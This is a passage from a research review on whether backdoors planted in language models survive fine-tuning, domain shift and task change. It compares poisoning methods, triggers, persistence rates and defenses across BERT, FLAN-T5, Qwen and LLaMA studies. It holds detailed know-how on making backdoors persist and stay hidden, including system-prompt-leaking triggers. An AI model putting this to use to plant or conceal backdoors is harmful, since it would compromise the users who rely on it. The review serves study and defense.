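Under this harsher training, the choice of source dataset makes a difference that was not visible under the gentler training. Plain poisoning averaged 17 percent across the three other source datasets, compared with 39.5 percent when the source was SST-2 itself. RIPPLe averaged 18 percent, compared with 50.5 percent, and RIPPLES averaged 53 percent, compared with 63.1 percent.

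But changing the learning rate and batch size had a larger effect than changing the source dataset. With no domain shift, the new settings cut the success rate of plain poisoning from 100 to 39.5 percent and lowered an ordinary model's clean accuracy by two points. In XLNet, the same settings left plain poisoning and RIPPLe with success rates between 10.5 and 15.1 percent, compared with 12.9 percent for a clean model, so no backdoor was detectable even where the attacker had used the user's own dataset.

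The toxicity results are less consistent. With faster training, RIPPLe scored 64.2 percent when the poisoning data came from OffensEval, 65.0 percent with Jigsaw and 66.7 percent with Twitter, so domain shift made little difference. RIPPLES fell from 100 percent with OffensEval to 81.7 percent with Jigsaw and 91.3 percent with Twitter.

Kurita and colleagues planted the RIPPLES backdoors again at the user's higher learning rate, to test whether they had failed because the attacker's rate no longer matched the user's. The LFR was 60.2 percent when the backdoor was planted using SST-2 itself, 53.1 percent using Yelp and 56.7 percent using Amazon, about the same as before. It was 100 percent using IMDb, but that classifier's clean accuracy was 50.9 percent, which is about chance.

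### The same two datasets, in both directions

Li, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*, used BERT with two pairs of datasets, and each dataset served as both the source and the downstream dataset. They had noticed that fine-tuning mostly changes a model's upper layers, where ordinary poisoning also has most of its effect. Their method spreads the backdoor through all the layers, including the lower ones that fine-tuning hardly changes. In one version, the backdoor responds only to two trigger words together.

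They used higher learning rates than Kurita and colleagues, 0.0001 for sentiment and 0.00005 for spam, and inserted one trigger per text, whatever its length. The figures are LFRs after clean training, in percent.

| Source → downstream | Clean model | Plain poisoning | RIPPLe | Layerwise | Layerwise, two-word trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 → SST-2 | 8.9 | 12.0 | 18.0 | 56.5 | 54.5 |
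| IMDb → SST-2 | 8.9 | 14.4 | 16.0 | 51.0 | 42.0 |
| IMDb → IMDb | 8.6 | 17.7 | 24.5 | 44.0 | 39.0 |
| SST-2 → IMDb | 8.6 | 11.0 | 11.5 | 15.0 | 13.8 |
| Lingspam → Lingspam | 0.7 | 82.1 | 85.2 | 81.2 | 91.2 |
| Enron → Lingspam | 0.7 | 44.2 | 36.2 | 79.2 | 92.0 |
| Enron → Enron | 0.4 | 33.6 | 20.4 | 48.4 | 72.4 |
| Lingspam → Enron | 0.4 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 32.2 |

On sentiment, plain poisoning and RIPPLe hardly beat the clean model even without a domain shift, so a shift could weaken them only slightly. The layerwise backdoors are more informative. With the clean model's rate subtracted, the backdoor from IMDb was 88 percent as strong on SST-2 as one planted with SST-2 itself, while the backdoor from SST-2 was only 18 percent as strong on IMDb as one planted with IMDb. The gap was wider for the spam datasets, at 98 percent from Enron to Lingspam and 4 percent from Lingspam to Enron.

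The two datasets in a pair are equally far apart whichever comes first, so distance alone can't explain this. Li and colleagues suggest that the results on IMDb are weak because its texts are long. SST-2 texts average 10 words and IMDb reviews 230, so a single trigger is a much smaller part of an IMDb review. They tested this by inserting more triggers into the IMDb reviews. For the layerwise backdoor planted with SST-2, the LFR rose from 15.0 percent with one trigger to 40.4 with five and 55.7 with ten.

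Much of the apparent forgetting was therefore dilution, meaning that the backdoor was still in the model but one trigger was too little to activate it in a long review. An attacker who plants the backdoor with long reviews presumably teaches the model to react to one odd word among hundreds, which would explain why the move from IMDb to SST-2 weakened the backdoor so little. The test is incomplete, though, because Li and colleagues don't report how a clean model, or one poisoned with IMDb itself, responds to ten triggers.

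The amount of training may also explain the difference between the two spam datasets. In their standard versions, Lingspam has about 2,900 emails and Enron more than 30,000, so three passes through Enron take roughly ten times as many training steps. The extra steps alone could erase more of the backdoor, which would also explain why the layerwise method reached 81.2 percent on Lingspam but only 48.4 percent on Enron when the attacker had the user's own data. The amount of training can't explain the sentiment results in the same way, because the backdoors survived better on SST-2, which has more examples than IMDb.

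Li and colleagues also plotted LFR against the learning rate, with SST-2 as both source and downstream dataset. All the backdoors worked at 0.00002. Plain poisoning and RIPPLe began to fade at about 0.00005, and their LFR fell below 50 percent at 0.00007. People commonly fine-tune BERT at rates between 0.00002 and 0.00005, so two users with ordinary settings could get different results from the same downloaded model.

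### Gone from the new text, still there on the old

In *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024) tested the model on the source dataset after the clean training, which none of the experiments above did. They used FLAN-T5, a family of Google models trained to follow written instructions, and asked it whether each review was positive or negative. They planted the backdoor by adding the phrase "tell me seriously" to the end of 181 positive reviews in SST-2 (5 percent of the positive reviews), without changing any labels. They then fine-tuned the model on clean Yelp or Amazon reviews and measured the attack success rate (ASR) on four datasets, counting only negative reviews. The results below are for the smaller model, which has 80 million parameters.

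| Test dataset | Model with no backdoor | Backdoored model | After 20,000 Yelp reviews | After 20,000 Amazon reviews | After 100,000 Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 9.9 | 99.2 | 86.4 | 72.4 | 52.9 |
| IMDb | 6.7 | 72.9 | 13.2 | 14.3 | 9.3 |
| Yelp | 3.0 | 85.0 | 11.1 | 22.5 | 5.0 |
| Amazon | 3.7 | 77.5 | 12.8 | 13.2 | 7.6 |

Before any clean training, the backdoor flipped 73 to 85 percent of negative reviews in datasets the attacker never used. After the model was trained on 20,000 clean Yelp reviews, the backdoor flipped only 11 percent of Yelp reviews. If we subtract the rate for the model with no backdoor, about 86 percent of the effect remained on SST-2 but only 10 percent on Yelp. This correction is approximate because the model with no backdoor was not trained on the Yelp reviews.

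The larger model, with 780 million parameters, showed a similar split. After the Yelp training, the backdoor's ASR was 65.1 percent on SST-2 and between 5.8 and 11.4 percent on the other datasets, where it had started at only 35 to 37 percent.

Anyone who tested the smaller model only on Yelp reviews would therefore miss a backdoor that still worked on most short movie reviews. Fine-tuning on five times as much Yelp data weakened the backdoor on SST-2 too, but the ASR there was still 52.9 percent. Accuracy on clean SST-2 reviews fell only from 90.6 to 88.5 percent, so the model had not forgotten the original task.

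Raghuram and colleagues suspect that the model learned the trigger together with other words that are common in SST-2. Training on Yelp reviews, which contain few of those words, would then undo only part of what the model had learned. This may be right, but it doesn't easily explain the IMDb results. IMDb reviews are also about films and probably share a good deal of vocabulary with SST-2, yet the backdoor collapsed on them even though the user never trained on IMDb.

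Text length would explain the pattern at least as well. The three-word trigger makes up nearly a quarter of the text when added to a ten-word sentence, but only about 1 percent when added to a 230-word review. A weakened trigger might still outweigh ten words of criticism but not several hundred. Rerunning the test with the IMDb reviews cut to ten words would help separate the two explanations.

How well a backdoor works on other datasets also depends on how the attacker planted it. When Raghuram and colleagues put the phrase at a random point in each review, the attack success rate (ASR) before any clean training was 63.8 percent on SST-2 but only 13 to 17 percent on the other datasets. When they instead poisoned 17 negative reviews and changed their labels to positive, the ASR on the other datasets was 94 to 98 percent.

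### How far apart the datasets are

All of these studies define domain shift only by their choice of datasets. No published study appears to have measured the distance between source and downstream text and compared it with the ASR. The datasets differ in several ways at once, and the experiments mostly can't separate the effects of those differences.

The datasets differ in vocabulary, among other things. Kurita and colleagues list up to ten words per dataset that point most strongly to the target label. The lists for IMDb, Yelp and Amazon all include "great", "excellent", "amazing", "perfect" and "best". The OffensEval list shares three words with the list for the Twitter source and only "thank" with the one for Jigsaw. The Enron and Lingspam lists share no words. Backdoor survival follows the same order, with sentiment backdoors surviving best and spam backdoors worst. But spam backdoors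 also did badly when the source and downstream datasets were the same, so the match may well be a coincidence.

Label balance is harder to judge because the sentiment datasets are all split about evenly between positive and negative, so comparing them doesn't test its effect. Lingspam is about 17 percent spam, compared with roughly 30 percent in the Enron emails that Kurita and colleagues tested on. The attack also changes the balance, because Kurita and colleagues added triggers to half of the source examples and trained the model to give those examples the target label. This would turn an even split into about three-quarters positive.

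*Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection* (2022) does define a "backdoor distance", but it compares the clean task with the backdoor task. It describes how unusual the planted behavior is, and would not tell us how far film reviews are from kettle reviews. Research on adapting models to new domains has a more suitable measure. One trains a classifier to guess which of two datasets a text came from and records its error rate, ε. The distance is then

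d = 2(1 − 2ε)

If the classifier can only guess, its error ε is 0.5 and the distance d is zero. If it is wrong 5 percent of the time, d is 1.8, close to the maximum of 2. A researcher could plant one backdoor, fine-tune copies of the model on a dozen review datasets for the same number of steps, and plot the surviving ASR against d. However, d is the same in both directions, so it can't explain why Li and colleagues found 88 percent survival one way and 18 percent the other. It would need to be combined with a measure that depends on direction, such as the difference in length.

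Another candidate is how well the backdoored model does on the user's task before the user trains it. Luong and Chen (2026) report this in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* for transfer from IMDb to SST-2 and from MR (sentences from film reviews) to CR (sentences from product reviews).

| Clean accuracy before fine-tuning | IMDb → SST-2 | MR → CR |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 75.8% | 86.2% |
| RoBERTa | 81.3% | 83.9% |
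| LLaMA | 51.1% | 75.1% |

All three models did better when the text changed from film reviews to product reviews than when it changed from long film reviews to short ones. CR may be an easier test, but the result is another hint that the format of the text matters more than its subject, and that "film reviews" is too broad a category to count as one domain.

### Similar text or the same labels

In every pair so far, both datasets use the same two labels. A backdoor might survive because the text is similar, or because the user is still training the model to choose between "positive" and "negative".

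Luong and Chen argue that the mix of labels affects whether a backdoor survives. When the source dataset has a similar mix to the user's dataset, they reason, the model can already do most of the user's task, so clean training makes only small adjustments and leaves the backdoor in place. Their argument is about low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which they find poor at removing backdoors.

Raghuram and colleagues' results are evidence against a general version of it. Their backdoored model already labeled 92.7 percent of Yelp reviews correctly, and fine-tuning on 20,000 clean examples raised this only to 96.3 percent. The model had little left to learn, yet the ASR on Yelp fell from 85 to 11 percent. They updated all the weights rather than using LoRA, which may be why the outcomes differ.

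Finding out whether shared labels or similar text matters more to a backdoor's survival would take an experiment that keeps the text and changes the labels. For example, a researcher could plant a sentiment backdoor with film reviews, then fine-tune one copy of the model to sort the same reviews by genre and another to label the sentiment of kettle reviews. If the second copy kept more of the backdoor, shared labels would look more important than similar text. Nobody seems to have run this comparison with the same amount of training for both copies.

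### Newer models

Tests on newer models show that a backdoor can weaken even when fine-tuning stays within the same domain. Cui and colleagues, working with the Qwen2.5 and LLaMA3 families, used SST-2 as both the source and downstream dataset, so the text and labels stayed the same. The ASR of their ordinary backdoor still fell to 70 percent. A second backdoor, whose trigger they had optimized to fit with the clean task, stayed at 100 percent through the same training, so the difference was due to the backdoor. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), which includes fine-tuning experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, also finds that continued clean training can lower the ASR, and calls for more research on how the planting method affects the decline.

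*Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models from Domain Shift* (2024) reports that small shifts in the test data had little effect on backdoors in models that handle both images and text. There was no clean training between planting and testing, so the result shows whether the backdoors work on shifted data, not whether they survive fine-tuning.

*You Are the Trigger* (2026) provides the most direct comparison of familiar and unfamiliar clean data, using a speech backdoor triggered by a particular person's voice. It fine-tuned a backdoored version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, on clean recordings from VoxCeleb, which contains the target speaker, and separately on VoxPopuli, which the model had not seen during the earlier fine-tuning. VoxCeleb reduced the backdoor's success rate to zero, whether or not the recordings included the target speaker, while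 VoxPopuli reduced it to at most 2.3 percent.

The backdoor survived better in a second speech model, built on Qwen2.5-3B. Fine-tuning this model on VoxPopuli lowered the backdoor's average success rate only from 46.5 to 32.5 percent, a persistence ratio of about 70 percent, whereas fine-tuning Whisper on clean VoxPopuli data had nearly removed the backdoor.

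## Experiments that change the task

In the experiments so far, the user and the attacker trained the model for the same task. Someone who downloads a sentiment classifier may instead train it to solve mathematics problems, and the effect on a backdoor is hard to predict. The new data contain no reviews or sentiment labels, so training on them may not affect the rule about "cf". But learning a very different task may change more of the weights the rule relies on.

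Few studies have tested whether backdoors survive a change of task, and they measure different things. The most detailed one measures retention by testing the trigger on the original task after the user has fine-tuned the model on a new one. Others test the trigger on the new task, where the attacker's target output may no longer exist.

### From film reviews to mathematics and code

Cui and colleagues used sentences from SST-2, the film-review dataset, to plant backdoors in three small models. The target output was the refusal "sorry, I cannot answer that." They then fine-tuned the models as a user would, in two rounds of three passes through the data each. The first round used 5,000 clean SST-2 sentences, and the second used 5,000 mathematics word problems from GSM8K and 467 programming exercises from MBPP. After each round, they added the trigger to film reviews and counted refusals.

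They compared several backdoors. The plain one used a fixed string of rare tokens as its trigger. The loss-optimized one used a trigger found by searching for text that made the refusal as likely as possible, and the aligned one used a trigger found by searching for text compatible with training on clean reviews. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on film reviews, in percent.

| Model | Backdoor | At release | After clean reviews | After mathematics and code |
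|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3.2-1B | Plain | 87 | 4 | 2 |
| | Loss-optimized | 100 | 77 | 29 |
| | Aligned | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Plain | 100 | 70 | below 30 |
| | Loss-optimized | 100 | 91 | 15 |
| | Aligned | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Plain | 46 | 0 | 0 |
| | Loss-optimized | 100 | 4 | 17 |
| | Aligned | 100 | 100 | 100 |

(They also tested the weight-edited BadEdit backdoors, whose steady ASR of about 50 percent probably comes from reviews that were negative anyway.)

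The plain backdoor was almost or entirely gone from the LLaMA model and the larger Qwen model before the task changed. In the LLaMA model, it lost 83 of its 87 points while the user was still training on film reviews. In the Qwen model, it worked less than half the time to begin with and was at zero before the mathematics started. These two results are therefore weak evidence that a change of task wipes out ordinary backdoors and spares the aligned one, although the last column seems to show this and Cui and colleagues interpret it roughly that way.

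The loss-optimized backdoor is better evidence that the second round had an effect. In the smallest model, it lost 9 points during the sentiment training and 76 afterwards. In the LLaMA model, it lost 23 and then 48. Both models still labeled 91 to 94 percent of clean reviews correctly at the end, so they had lost much of the backdoor but could still do the task.

In the larger Qwen model, the success rate of the same kind of backdoor rose instead, from 4 to 17 percent. If each measurement used 100 prompts, the 95 percent intervals are about 2 to 10 and 11 to 26 percent, so the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain the increase, though another training run might not repeat it. The trigger had almost stopped working after training on the clean reviews, but it recovered some of its effect while the user trained on only clean data.

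### What the second round contained

In the second round, Cui and colleagues also included 2,000 clean film-review sentences from SST-2, which made up about 27 percent of that round's examples. Users who want a model to keep an old skill often mix old examples into new training like this, a practice called replay. Training on the same kind of data had just removed most of the plain backdoor from the LLaMA model.

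The mathematics, the code or the extra sentiment training could therefore have caused the loss-optimized backdoor in that model to fall from 77 to 29 percent. The number of additional steps could also have caused the drop, regardless of the data.

The smallest model probably also had reviews replayed in the user's second round. Without replay, the fall from 91 to 15 percent would be the clearest case so far of a task change erasing a backdoor. The appendix mentions replay only for the two larger models, but the caption of the main results implies that all three had it. The accuracy figures also suggest this. The smallest model with the loss-optimized backdoor labeled 90.9 percent of reviews correctly before the second round and 91.7 percent after it, whereas the larger Qwen model lost over 13 points when Cui and colleagues deliberately left the reviews out.

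Two more runs would help separate the causes. The first would train the model on mathematics and code immediately after the backdoor is planted, with no training on clean reviews. The second would replace the mathematics and code with the same number of steps on clean reviews. If the ASR fell just as far in the second run, there would be no reason to attribute the drop to the change of task.

Cui and colleagues reversed the two rounds once, for the aligned backdoor in the larger Qwen model. Its ASR was 99 percent after training on mathematics and code and 98 percent after the clean reviews that followed, so it didn't need the sentiment training first to survive. They don't report the reversed order for the plain or loss-optimized backdoors, which are the ones where the order could change the conclusion.

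### Keeping the old task and keeping the backdoor

In the abstract of the version published in March 2026, Cui and colleagues put the aligned backdoor's persistence at over 99 percent, but this figure depends on how the user trains. For the larger Qwen model, they compared three ways of doing the second round (all figures are percentages).

| Training on mathematics and code | ASR on film reviews | Sentiment accuracy | Mathematics accuracy | Code accuracy |
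|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, no film reviews | 67 | 80.8 | 46.0 | 45.8 |
| All weights, with replay | 100 | 87.8 | 41.0 | 46.2 |
| Part of the model frozen | 100 | 95.0 | 58.2 | 9.8 |

The backdoor weakened only in the run where sentiment accuracy fell furthest. Cui and colleagues conclude that protecting the old task also protects the backdoor. If so, users who apply replay or freezing, which are common ways to stop a model from forgetting, would also be protecting the backdoor.

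In the run without film reviews, the ASR fell by 33 percent. If guessing would score 50 percent, the model's sentiment accuracy above chance fell by a similar amount, about 30 percent. But a model just trained on mathematics might sometimes answer a review with a calculation or other text that contains neither label, in which case the right baseline would be closer to zero. Measured from zero, sentiment accuracy fell by only 14 percent, less than half the drop in ASR. Cui and colleagues don't break down the mistakes, so the evidence that the backdoor and the sentiment skill faded together is weaker than it first appears.

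It is also not obvious that replay should protect a backdoor. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) gives the standard reasoning for replay: if a model's outputs on the old data stay the same, so should its performance on tasks that overlap with those data. The paper demonstrates this with a 2-million-parameter model that learned addition, digit reversal, sorting and a second kind of addition, one after another. Mixing in examples of the earlier tasks that the model had generated itself eliminated the forgetting.

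The replayed film reviews, however, contained no triggers, so they directly preserve only the model's answers to ordinary reviews. Replay can preserve the backdoor only if the triggered response shares enough of the model's internal computation with ordinary sentiment labeling. The aligned trigger may meet this condition, since Cui and colleagues chose it for its compatibility with clean training. The plain trigger apparently doesn't, because clean reviews cut its ASR in the LLaMA model from 87 to 4 percent. Replay might therefore protect one backdoor and erase another, but Cui and colleagues compared training with and without replay only for the aligned backdoor, in one model.

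Replay examples that the model generates itself could carry a different risk, because a backdoored model might reproduce triggered reviews from its old training data. The user would then be training on poison again. The tiny model's generated examples looked just like its old training data, but neither study tested whether a backdoored model would generate triggered reviews.

Freezing part of the model preserved both the backdoor and the sentiment accuracy, but the model's code accuracy was 9.8 percent, compared with about 46 percent in the other two runs. Cui and colleagues do not report mathematics or code scores from before this round, so it is unclear how much the partly frozen model learned. If the training changed the model little, the backdoor would naturally survive.

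The aligned backdoor may also have reduced accuracy enough for a user to notice. After the second round with replay, the larger Qwen model solved 41 percent of the mathematics problems, compared with 58.9 percent for a model that never had a backdoor. Its sentiment accuracy was 87.8 percent, compared with 93.6. Because 41 is a round figure, it may come from a sample of only 100 problems, but even then the confidence interval would be 32 to 51 percent, well below 58.9. The damage may be specific to one run, since the other two models showed no such deficit in mathematics and the run with the rounds reversed scored 57 to 58 percent.

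### Other source tasks and a milder change

Sentiment labels are short and easy to learn, so a backdoor planted with them might be unusual. Cui and colleagues therefore planted the aligned backdoor in the larger Qwen model with GSM8K mathematics problems instead. Its ASR stayed at 100 percent after both rounds of clean training, while accuracy on the mathematics fell from 52.1 to 51.5 percent between the two rounds. Retention in this case doesn't depend on the source task being a two-way choice. But because the model kept its skill at mathematics, the experiment doesn't show what happens to the backdoor when the model loses that skill.

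They also tried a smaller change of task, from SST-2 to SST-5, in which the model sorts film-review sentences into five grades of sentiment instead of two. The ASR was again 100 percent. This is close to an experiment that keeps the text and changes the labels, which could help explain why backdoors survive domain shifts. But it used only the aligned backdoor, which survived nearly everything else as well. A weaker backdoor would have been more informative because its ASR would have been more likely to fall.

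Cui and colleagues cite earlier work by Xu and colleagues (2023) on a task change with a backdoor that nobody had tuned for persistence. The trigger was in the instruction that tells the model what to do, rather than in the text it had to classify. Xu and colleagues found that a backdoor planted in one classification task may persist after fine-tuning on another. This is most naturally read as a result about retention. The task change is milder than going from reviews to mathematics, because the model still has to pick one label from a short list.

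They also report two other results as transfer. The poisoned models carried the attack over to 15 varied text-generation datasets without additional training. This report calls that reach, so the result can't show how much of the backdoor would remain after a user's fine-tuning. They also found that an attacker could apply the same poisoned instruction to many other datasets. That seems to be a finding about reusing a trigger's wording rather than about whether a planted backdoor survives a change of task.

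### Trying the trigger inside the new task

Cui and colleagues measured ASR only on film reviews, so it remains unknown whether a user who had switched entirely to mathematics would encounter the backdoor. They could have tested this by adding their trigger to mathematics problems and counting refusals, since refusing to answer is a nuisance in any task.

*MetaBackdoor* comes closer to measuring carry-over, using a backdoor that makes the model leak its system prompt. The leak succeeded in up to 100 percent of trials before any clean training and in about 40 percent after fine-tuning on news classification. The paper describes the model as overriding its classification task to leak the prompt, which suggests that the test inputs were news stories.

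A fall from 100 to 40 percent would be a persistence ratio of about 40 percent if the test inputs were comparable, but they may not have been. The trigger is also unusual because it is the length of the input, not a particular word. In the original test, the leak rate rose steeply at around 64 tokens. Ordinary training data never contain "cf", but some news stories, together with their instructions, are presumably longer than 64 tokens. The user's clean data may therefore have included triggered inputs paired with correct answers, which directly contradict the backdoor. That could explain part of the fall, and it makes the result a poor guide to how a word trigger would fade. Any long enough story might also set off the backdoor without an attacker.

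### When the target label no longer exists

Replacing a classifier's output layer removes the attacker's target label, so ASR is no longer defined. In *The Ripple Effect*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) measured what the trigger does in this case. They planted backdoors in four text models of 110 to 220 million parameters (BERT, BART, GPT-2 and T5), replaced the output layer with a new one for an unrelated task, and trained only that layer. Their triggers were ordinary words such as "Trump", which replaced the first word of each text.

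One of the new tasks was DBPedia, in which the classifier sorts short descriptions into 14 classes such as companies, athletes and plants. The table gives the class to which BERT assigned the most descriptions containing the trigger "Trump".

| Backdoor's source task and target label | Most common class with the trigger | Share without the trigger | Share with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, "Positive" | Album | 19.2% | 80.8% |
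| Sentiment, "Negative" | Animal | 6.1% | 99.9% |
| News topic, "Business" | Company | 10.8% | 100% |
| News topic, "Sports" | Athlete | 8.0% | 100% |
| News topic, "World" | Office Holder | 9.5% | 99.9% |
| News topic, "Sci/Tech" | Animal | 17.0% | 98.9% |

The attacker chose none of these outcomes. A backdoor meant to make film reviews negative ended up turning nearly every description into an animal.

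To compare tasks, Zhang and colleagues measure how far the trigger shifts the whole spread of labels. If P(j) is the share of triggered inputs that receive label j, and Q(j) is the share when the trigger is absent, the Kullback-Leibler divergence is

D = sum over all labels j of P(j) × ln(P(j) / Q(j))

D is zero when the two spreads are identical. If the trigger sends every input to one label that normally receives a share q of inputs, D equals −ln q. For the "Business" backdoor, −ln 0.108 is about 2.22, which matches the reported value.

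This makes D hard to compare between tasks. When all predictions collapse into one of two equally common labels, D is ln 2, or 0.69. With 14 equally common labels, it is 2.64. In a larger model with 1.3 billion parameters, a trigger sent 98.8 percent of tweets to one of two labels that had been evenly split. D was 0.63, close to the two-label maximum of 0.69.

D can also be zero when a trigger does damage. If a trigger switched every "sports" label to "business" and every "business" label to "sports", and there were equally many of each, the overall shares wouldn't change. Counting the inputs whose labels change would detect this.

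Zhang and colleagues describe such side effects as pervasive. They are common, but their size varies widely. In BART, the trigger "Trump" produced a D of 0.03 on DBPedia when the target was "Positive" and 1.68 when it was "Negative". Across ten other tasks, D stayed below 0.05 on eight with the "Positive" target and exceeded 0.5 on seven with the "Negative" target. Perhaps BART already treats most neutral text as mildly positive, so the trigger has little left to change, but that wouldn't explain why the "Positive" backdoor had a large effect in BERT and GPT-2.

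They also don't appear to have tested the trigger words in classifiers built on a clean model. Even without a backdoor, "Trump" might push some news stories towards a particular topic. But the word alone seems much less likely to make a classifier label descriptions of villages and albums as animals, so the missing comparison probably doesn't undermine the main result.

### Why the trigger picks a particular new label

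When Zhang and colleagues plotted the models' internal representations of the texts, the triggered inputs formed clusters clearly separate from the ordinary ones. A simple explanation is that the backdoor gives very different texts nearly the same representation. The new output layer was never trained on representations like this one, but it must assign every input a label, so these texts all get the same label.

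The label might then reflect the meaning the model associates with that position. Zhang and colleagues reject this as the root cause. They accept that "Business" is related to "Company" and "Sports" to "Athlete", but see no such link between "World" and "Office Holder" or between "Sci/Tech" and "Animal".

The first of those rejections is questionable. World news is largely about politicians, who make up the class "Office Holder". In seven of the eight combinations of model and trigger word, the "World" backdoor sent almost every description to that class. Four models with different architectures are unlikely to agree so often by chance. For these news backdoors, at least, the trigger seems to carry some of the meaning of its old label into the new task. The sentiment backdoors were less consistent. On a test of whether sentences are grammatical, the BERT backdoors for "Positive" mostly produced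 "Acceptable", and those for "Negative" mostly produced "Unacceptable". But on DBPedia, the "Negative" backdoor produced the animal class in BERT and the company class in T5.

### Carry-over without forgetting

In these experiments, the backdoor carries over in a loose sense, since the trigger affects the new task after the user's training. But the results can't show that a backdoor resists forgetting, because the user changed none of the weights that hold it. Training the whole model might weaken or remove the effect.

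Some of the new classifiers were also inaccurate. The DBPedia test set has equal numbers from every class, so a perfect classifier would assign 7.1 percent of the descriptions to each. Without the trigger, the BERT classifier with the "Negative" backdoor labeled 17.4 percent as albums and 1.4 percent as written works. Adding up the excess over 7.1 percent for every class it chose too often shows that it mislabeled at least a fifth of these descriptions. The trigger might disrupt a better classifier less, but "Negative" backdoors still badly disrupted the BART classifiers, which spread ordinary descriptions almost evenly across the classes.

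Zhang and colleagues did test one method that changes the backdoored weights, a published defense that continues the model's pre-training before the user begins. On three tasks, it reduced D from between 0.60 and 1.06 to below 0.10. But accuracy on the source task, sorting news into four topics, fell from 92.1 to 26.5 percent, which is about chance. The defense may have destroyed the model's ability to distinguish news topics along with the backdoor, or the old output layer may no longer fit the altered model beneath it. In the second case, retraining that layer would restore the accuracy, but Zhang and colleagues don't determine which explanation is correct.

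A user who noticed that every text starting with "Trump" received the same label would have good reason to distrust the model. But an attacker can hide this sign. Zhang and colleagues trained other versions of the backdoors not to affect unrelated tasks, and D then fell below 0.1 in most cases. So a user who sees no strange pattern in the new task can't conclude that the model is clean.

They then checked whether these quieter backdoors still worked when the user kept the attacker's task and changed only the text, again training just the output layer. They report high ASRs and conclude that fine-tuning doesn't eliminate the backdoor. But they compute ASR over every triggered input, including those that already belong to the target class. With BART, a backdoor from IMDb reviews had an ASR of 61.5 percent on SST-2, where half the test sentences were positive, so the trigger can have flipped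 only about 23 to 32 percent of the negative ones. On BBC news stories, a "Sports" backdoor in BART had an ASR of 30.9 percent when a quarter of the stories were about sport, so it changed roughly 8 percent of the others. Other combinations had much higher ASRs, including 96.1 percent for GPT-2's "Negative" backdoor on SST-2. But the "Sports" trigger in BART lost most of its effect on the new text even though the weights that stored the backdoor hadn't changed.

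## Experiments with backdoors that are not tied to one task

When a user replaces a classifier's output layer, a label-tied backdoor may still push texts containing the trigger towards some label in the new task, but only by accident. A task-agnostic backdoor is designed to do this. The attacker trains the model to produce the same internal vector whenever the trigger appears, without choosing a label.

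Three groups tested backdoors that were not tied to one task in 2021, and all reported that the backdoors worked on tasks the attacker knew nothing about. Later measurements of two of these backdoors range from 11 to 100 percent, partly because the downstream datasets differed and partly because the researchers counted different things.

### A vector in place of a label

The standard version of BERT turns a text into a list of 768 numbers, and a small output layer turns that list into a label. Normally the list depends on the text's content, but in a model with a task-agnostic backdoor, all texts containing the trigger get nearly the same list.

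In *Patronus*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used cosine similarity to measure how much a trigger changes a text's vector. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In a clean BERT model, adding the trigger hardly changed the vector, and the similarity between the vectors with and without it was 0.97. In a backdoored model, that similarity was 0.08, while different texts containing the trigger had a similarity of 0.99 to each other.

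A toy example shows why this can work across tasks. Suppose the vector has only two numbers, a and b. Good reviews give (1, 0), bad reviews give (−1, 0), and any review with the trigger gives (0, 5). The user adds an output layer that computes

score = w₁a + w₂b

and answers "positive" if the score is above zero. Training on clean reviews makes w₁ positive, say 2. But b is zero in every clean review, so w₂ never affects the user's results, and training leaves it at its random starting value. If that value is 0.1, the trigger gives a score of 0.5, and every review containing it comes out positive. If it is −0.1, they all come out negative. Both classifiers label every clean review correctly.

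The same thing would happen if the user trained the output layer to recognize spam. The attacker can't know the resulting label in advance because it depends on an output layer that doesn't exist yet. In a real model, clean texts vary in every direction, so the label depends on the downstream dataset as well as the random initialization.

Users usually train the whole model, which can also change the vector. If a bad review with the trigger now gives (−0.8, 1), the first classifier scores it −1.6 + 0.1 = −1.5 and labels it negative again. The backdoor has weakened, and the review's content now outweighs the trigger's remaining effect.

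### The early tests

In *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2021) planted a backdoor called NeuBA, with six triggers, in BERT and in RoBERTa, a similar model. They then fine-tuned each model on three clean datasets: SST-2, Enron and OLID, a set of tweets labelled offensive or inoffensive. After fine-tuning, they gave the model each trigger on its own and took the label it predicted as that trigger's target. They counted successes only on texts from other classes, so their ASR is a label flip rate.

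The ASR was between 91.9 and 100 percent for BERT and between 96.7 and 100 percent for RoBERTa. But these figures use only the best of the six triggers for each label, and the ASR varied between runs. For the label "positive" on SST-2, BERT's ASR averaged 93 percent over five runs with a standard deviation of 13.7 points, which is what four runs near 100 percent and one near 66 would give.

NeuBA's attack success rate fell when the trigger words also appeared in the clean data, dropping below 20 percent on Enron. Higher learning rates also weakened the backdoor, but they could reduce accuracy on clean texts. Resetting the layer just below BERT's output layer cut the attack success rate on SST-2 to 7 percent for "positive" but only to 58 percent for "negative". Removing neurons that were inactive on clean text and then fine-tuning again brought both rates below 13 percent.

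In *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021) objected to testing short and long texts with the same number of triggers. They instead counted the fewest copies of a trigger needed to flip each text's label. The table compares their backdoor with one planted using SST-2 and RIPPLES, the label-tied method from Kurita and colleagues. Lower numbers mean a stronger trigger.

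| Downstream dataset | RIPPLES, planted with SST-2 | Task-agnostic |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film-review sentences) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 2.35 | 1.30 |
| IMDb (long film reviews) | 4.03 | 1.53 |
| OffensEval (offensive tweets) | 1.95 | 1.00 |
| Twitter (abusive tweets) | 6.27 | 1.14 |
| Enron (spam) | 9.30 | 5.02 |
| Lingspam (spam) | 8.85 | 6.17 |

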